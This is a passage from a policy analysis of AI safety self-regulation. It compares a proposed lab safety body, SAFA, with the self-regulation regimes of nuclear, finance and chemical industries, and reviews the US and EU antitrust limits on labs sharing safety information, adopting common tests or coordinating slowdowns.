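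American reactors became much more reliable in the following years. They produced less than 60 percent of their maximum output in 1980 and almost 90 percent in 2000, and unplanned emergency shutdowns became far rarer. INPO probably contributed, but the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators earn more from a reactor that rarely stops. Every nuclear company joined INPO, so researchers can't estimate its effect by comparing members with non-members.

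AI labs would find INPO's method hard to copy. In INPO's early years, most nuclear companies were regional monopolies, so an engineer from Ohio could inspect a plant in Georgia without learning anything that would help a competitor win its customers. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn a lot about a direct competitor's plans. Embedded evaluators such as METR avoid most of this problem because they don't build competing models. But they are also less likely to have run a large training project, so they may lack the kind of hands-on experience that INPO's visiting inspectors bring.

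### Responsible Care: promises without sanctions

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body for the American chemical industry, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to accept principles and codes of practice on subjects such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies, and they assessed their own progress. In the programme's first decade, the association didn't require outside inspections, publish each company's results or expel anyone for breaking the codes.

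In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They followed about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996. The plants belonged to some 1,500 companies, both inside and outside the programme. American plants above a certain size must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. King and Lenox weighted these releases by each chemical's toxicity, then compared each plant's total with what they would expect for its size and industry.

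Suppose a plant releases 130 tonnes of pollution when similar plants release 100. A few years later it releases 117 tonnes and the others release 90. It has cut its pollution by a tenth but is still 30 percent dirtier than its peers, so by this measure it hasn't improved. Under this method, members get no credit for progress the whole industry was making anyway through new laws or better equipment.

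King and Lenox found that companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join, and that members then improved more slowly than non-members. This is probably because a company with a poor record could benefit from the programme's good name without doing the expensive work behind it. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. Their comparison can't fully rule out that the companies that joined would have improved slowly anyway, but it doesn't support the idea that the programme made them cleaner.

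Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that membership raised toxic air pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme (*Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, 2013), but reduced accidents by more than two thirds (*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, 2013). An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its staff, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. A programme without sanctions may therefore help companies do things that are already in their interest.

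SAFA might show a similar pattern. Labs have strong reasons of their own to prevent theft of their models and to keep AI agents from breaking into other companies, so they may well follow good advice on both. They have less reason to delay releasing a profitable model because it might help someone build a weapon.

Responsible Care attracted companies with something to hide, whereas SAFA's three founders received the best grades in the Future of Life Institute's latest index. But if SAFA admitted members without testing them, careless labs would also want to join for the prestige Hassabis expects.

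### What SAFA has and lacks

| | FINRA | INPO | Responsible Care in its first decade | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do companies have to join? | Yes, by law | In practice, because their insurer requires it | Only to belong to the trade association | Undecided |
| Who checks them? | FINRA's examiners | INPO staff and experts from other plants | Mostly the companies themselves | Qualified outside auditors, and possibly SAFA |
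| What can a bad result cost? | Fines, suspension or a ban | Higher premiums and embarrassment before peers | Very little | Nothing announced |
| Which agency can step in? | The SEC | The nuclear regulator | None with a role in the programme | None |

SAFA's auditors would make it an improvement on Responsible Care, provided that members have to use them and act on their findings. Like INPO, it would have few enough members for their leaders to know each other's records. Those leaders have had some experience of a shared loss, because the Hugging Face break-in led politicians to question the whole industry.

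SAFA lacks a consequence that its members can't escape by leaving. A company that left INPO would lose its insurance, and one that left FINRA would lose the right to do business. A lab that left SAFA would lose some prestige, perhaps only briefly if a rival left too.

Breaking SAFA's rules could have such a consequence without an act of Congress. Insurers could charge labs more for failing an audit, as the nuclear insurer does after a poor rating, and banks or government departments could refuse to buy models that hadn't passed SAFA's tests. The labs could also agree by contract to pay penalties for breaking the rules. The reported plan includes none of these measures.

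A state could also give the rules legal force by adopting them. But according to Random Lengths News, the experts advising California want the state to write its own rules and to be able to limit how far labs use AI to develop more capable AI. If California follows their advice, labs will have to meet its standards whether or not they belong to SAFA.

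## What competition law lets rival labs agree on

If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic set common safety standards through SAFA, they will be making an agreement with competitors about their products. American courts are suspicious of such agreements because customers usually lose when rivals stop competing. In September 2026, Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust exemption for some safety talks between labs. OpenAI said its own talks didn't need one, and the head of Cohere accused the leading labs of forming a cartel.

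### Two ways to judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains someone, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints.

Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are usually illegal *per se*, meaning that courts don't consider whether they had benefits. If the only two bakers in a town agree to bake no more than 500 loaves a day each, they can't defend the agreement by showing that it reduced waste. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Two bakers who share a delivery van would probably win under this test, because sharing lowers their costs and they still compete for customers.

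Good intentions do little to protect an agreement between competitors. A society of American engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978 and refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis of the 2026 proposals to slow AI development, cites this case and warns that no safety argument is likely to save an agreement that a court regards as a bare limit on output.

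The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce antitrust law, but private plaintiffs bring most of the cases. A company that loses a private suit normally pays three times the damage, so an agreement that cost customers $100 million would cost the companies $300 million. Customers can still sue even if officials promise not to act.

### The guidelines that officials withdrew in 2024

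From 2000 to 2024, companies could consult official guidelines on working with competitors. Officials would apply the rule of reason to any restriction that a useful joint project reasonably needed, even if that kind of restriction was normally illegal in itself. They also presumed some projects lawful, such as those whose partners together held at most 20 percent of the market. Joint research could qualify if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it.

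The two agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. According to the American Action Forum, a think tank, the agencies called the analytical methods outdated and said the guidelines didn't deal with technologies such as AI. Aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* quotes Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, as complaining that the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark".

In February 2026 the agencies asked the public whether they should write new guidelines. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, asked them to cover AI safety and security specifically. The agencies were still working on an update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

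The withdrawal of the guidelines may have hurt the leading labs less than this suggests. Felstead doubts that the old limits on market share and competing research would have helped them, presumably because so few companies train the most advanced models. The members of the Frontier Model Forum also signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025, three months after the withdrawal.

### Four agreements, from safest to riskiest

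| Agreement | How a court would probably judge it | Existing protection |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a security flaw | Lawful under the rule of reason | A policy statement from 2014 and an act from 2015, both on cybersecurity |
| Adopting a common test | Lawful under the rule of reason, unless the test shuts out competitors | An act from 1993 on joint research and standards |
| Refusing to release models that fail the test | Possibly illegal in itself | None, unless the government requires or approves it |
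| Slowing training together | Probably illegal in itself | None, unless the government requires or approves it |

Suppose OpenAI finds a prompt that makes most companies' models reveal private data and warns Google. The warning makes Google's customers safer without reducing anyone's choice of products. The US antitrust agencies announced in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to cause antitrust problems, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains. Congress went further in 2015 and exempted such exchanges from antitrust law.

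Both measures concern attacks on computer systems, so they may not cover a warning that a model explains how to make a nerve agent. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a similar exemption for AI companies. It would let them warn each other about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. Asianet Newsable reported, citing one unnamed person, that lawmakers had added the proposal to the annual defence bill by mid-September.

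OpenAI would have to leave its business plans out of the warning. If it mentioned that the flaw affects a model launching in March at half the current price, Google could adjust its own launch and prices. Felstead notes that exchanges like this can weaken competition even without a formal agreement. He sees a similar problem when a lab gets access to a competitor's unreleased model, because it may learn commercial secrets. Agreements to test each other's models before release would therefore need more legal care than the 2025 tests, which covered models already on sale.

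Labs also have some protection if they develop a common test, such as one for whether a model can help a novice make a virus. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research under contract and to the work of standards organisations. Those who notify the agencies in advance can limit any damages to the actual harm, so the $300 million in the earlier example would fall to $100 million. Felstead thinks that designing safety tests together and exchanging technical benchmarks would probably qualify.

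A common test can still harm competition if it keeps others out of the market. OpenAI could easily afford a test that costs $5 million per model, but a start-up might not. As aicentral notes, a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences whether a competitor's model passes. The labs would face less legal risk if any developer could run the test and have a say in its design, and if each lab decided for itself how to respond to a bad result.

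The legal risk rises sharply once labs promise each other not to release a model that fails. They are then agreeing to limit what customers can buy, and the 1993 act excludes agreements that restrict how members market or distribute their products. Felstead works through this problem using Alaga and Schuett's four versions of coordinated pausing:

- *Each lab decides for itself.* There is little risk, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. Labs may even end up with identical policies, as long as they haven't agreed on them.
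- *The labs sign a contract.* There is a considerable risk that a court will find it illegal in itself.
- *Each lab makes a separate agreement with the same auditor.* The effect is similar, because one lab's failed test stops another lab's work, but an independent auditor with objective tests gives the labs a better argument for the rule of reason.
- *The law requires the pause.* Labs that obey it don't violate antitrust law.

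The argument for the auditor draws on a 1984 Supreme Court case about college football. The Court applied the rule of reason because teams have to agree on some rules to have a sport at all, but it still ruled against the national association that had restricted its member colleges. AI labs would find this harder to argue, since they already sell models without any such agreement.

A joint slowdown looks even more like a limit on output. Amodei suggested that labs might agree to limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training runs they do, or their use of AI to improve AI. Holland & Knight thinks each of these limits raises its own antitrust questions. A court would view labs more favorably if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable, but this would leave them as free to race as before.

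Labs could also break competition law by dividing up the work. If OpenAI agreed to serve only consumers and Anthropic only businesses, they would avoid some duplication and face less pressure to race, but Felstead gives almost exactly this arrangement as an example of market allocation, which is illegal in itself. He also sees a problem with OpenAI's charter promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to AGI and start assisting it. OpenAI can decide alone to stop competing, but it would presumably need the other lab's consent to assist it, which could turn the arrangement into an illegal agreement.

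### How the law could make room for safety

Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most safety cooperation if someone challenged it. He worries that labs avoid it anyway because they can't be sure of this, and he suggests several remedies.

Congress could give the most reliable protection. It could exempt the sharing of information about AI risks, as it did for cybersecurity. It could also amend the 1993 act to allow pauses in development, provided that labs agree on them through an open process, limit their duration and let others review them. Review would be essential because a lab that had fallen behind would benefit from a pause whether or not the danger was real. But Felstead acknowledges that Congress passes few laws of this kind.

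The agencies could act faster by issuing new guidelines that treat defined kinds of safety work as lawful. The guidelines would reassure labs about government enforcement but not about private lawsuits, and a later administration could withdraw them. Courts might still give them some weight.

Labs can ask the Justice Department to review a planned agreement in advance. The department answers that it will sue, that it doesn't intend to sue, or that it won't say. An answer that it doesn't intend to sue describes only its present intentions. In 2025 Felstead wrote that no frontier lab had yet made such a request, possibly because an unclear answer would leave the lab worse off.

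The Defense Production Act might offer labs another way to agree on a slowdown. Felstead mentions that it lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies to help with national defence, which may protect the companies from antitrust claims. A slowdown might qualify if the government saw uncontrolled AI as a threat to national security. But President Trump opposes slowing down, so he seems very unlikely to approve such an agreement.

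### The dispute over an exemption

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei wrote that officials wouldn't have to take part in the labs' discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Two days later Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or new laws, according to Stan. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then said the company's talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver.

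The two companies disagreed less than it seems. Lehane was talking about safety discussions, which antitrust law mostly allows. Amodei also wanted labs to coordinate their pace, and he called that coordination "legally challenging".

Antitrust officials were skeptical. Ferguson, stressing that he was speaking personally, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He feared that the combination would protect established companies from newcomers. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said legitimate safety cooperation didn't need an exemption because the law doesn't forbid it.

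Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, was more open. On 17 September he said the government was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He also said any leading lab with a concern could meet with his office, but none had asked to, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reported that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Judging by the article's title, the administration seems to have been unimpressed.

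The consumers who sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September claim that Amodei's essay was an offer and that the other companies' public replies accepted it. They say Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies knew the legal risk, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one shows intent. They want an injunction and triple damages for paying subscribers, who they say will get less for their money if AI improves more slowly. According to Stan, their complaint contains no internal documents, and they don't claim that the safety fears are fake. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation.

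The case's obvious weakness is that the executives endorsed a general idea without naming a limit, date or penalty. There is also no public evidence that any lab slowed down because another had promised to, and Musk predicted that research wouldn't slow. Still, the companies have to pay lawyers to argue this. If the court lets the plaintiffs use the waiver request as evidence, labs will also have a reason not to ask publicly what the law allows.

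### The charge that the labs are forming a cartel

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, made the charge the day after Amodei's essay came out. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he agrees that AI is risky and needs guardrails, but objects to a few dominant companies writing the rules and deciding how fast the technology advances.

He offers two precedents. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission gave three credit rating agencies a special status without publishing how others could earn it. The agencies took payment from the companies whose bonds they graded, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. In 1985 European carmakers won an exemption from competition rules after arguing that cars were too complex and dangerous for anyone to sell and service without restriction.

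The rating agencies are the better comparison because AI labs would also pay their own auditors, and SAFA would decide which auditors are qualified. SAFA could avoid part of the problem by publishing its criteria and accepting any auditor who meets them. The European exemption is less relevant because it covered contracts between carmakers and their dealers, not agreements between rival carmakers.

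A joint slowdown could be profitable even if everyone involved feared AI. Suppose three labs each earn $30 billion a year and spend $20 billion on training. If one lab alone cut that spending by a quarter, it would lose customers to the other two. If all three made the same cut, and customers had no better alternative, each would keep its revenue and save $5 billion. Outsiders couldn't tell from the agreement whether the labs wanted safety or the money.

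But customers might well have alternatives. If Meta, xAI or a Chinese lab didn't slow down, it could soon overtake the three, so a slowdown by those three alone would not work well as a cartel. The charge is more convincing if the leading labs also help write rules that bind their competitors.

Amodei's answer is government regulation of all American frontier companies, including unwilling ones, which he wrote would be the most effective way to pace AI. The American Conservative's opinion piece *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* replies that large companies can afford to comply with strict rules and new ones can't. This is a reasonable worry, though lawmakers could reduce it by applying the rules only to the most capable models.

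Lehane defended the companies' talks by pointing to industries such as aviation, where competitors help each other with safety. But airlines do this without agreeing to fly less, so his example supports sharing safety information but not a joint slowdown.

Gomez also has an interest in the outcome, because Cohere competes with the labs he criticises and had the lowest score in Stelling and colleagues' study of safety frameworks. He could still be right about who should decide. He told an investment conference that solutions should come from the public and governments, in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). Amodei's call for legislation is fairly close to this position.

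### The rules in Europe

An American exemption would not protect labs in the European Union, where the law is more flexible in one respect but stricter in another. Officials there don't have to prove a formal agreement, only that companies knowingly coordinated their behaviour or, in some cases, exchanged sensitive information. A European Commission official recently stressed this point about software that sets prices (Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026)). Labs that told each other their training plans and then all slowed down could therefore be in legal trouble even without a contract.

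But EU law also has a written exception for companies that can show a restriction improves products or technology, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and doesn't eliminate competition. A common test would probably meet these conditions more easily than a general slowdown. The EU's top antitrust official doesn't seem eager to make exceptions for AI. In September, Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported the official's view that competition makes AI safer, which is the opposite of what supporters of pacing believe.

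### Barrier, deterrent or excuse

Antitrust law looks like a modest deterrent to most safety cooperation. It is probably a real barrier only to binding agreements that hold back models or slow their development. Felstead and Holland & Knight both see a serious risk that courts would find such agreements illegal in themselves, and the engineers' case suggests that a safety argument wouldn't make them legal. No court has yet ruled on an AI slowdown, so this is a prediction. The law doesn't stop a lab from pausing alone, as OpenAI and Anthropic each did in 2026.

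There is decent evidence that the law deters labs from less drastic cooperation. Anthropic told a government agency in 2024 that clearer rules would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". The Forum's members needed about a year to work out what they could share, partly for legal reasons. In April 2026, when a journalist asked about the labs' joint effort against model copying, the acting head of the antitrust division said the division monitored this (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). But labs shared information and tested each other's models in 2025 without any official guidelines, so they can overcome the deterrent when they want to. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also thinks they have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

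Some suspect that labs use the law as an excuse, mainly because they did so little to find out what it allows. Anthropic had been asking for clarity since 2024, but in mid-September 2026 Woodward was still waiting for a lab to request a meeting. A company may fear that a meeting will lead to an investigation, so this doesn't prove bad faith. The law also can't explain why labs weakened their own safety frameworks, because a lab can keep its own promises without an agreement with anyone else.

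New guidance from the Justice Department would help to show whether antitrust law is what keeps labs from testing each other's unreleased models. If the guidance clearly allowed this testing and labs still didn't do it, they could no longer give antitrust law as the reason.
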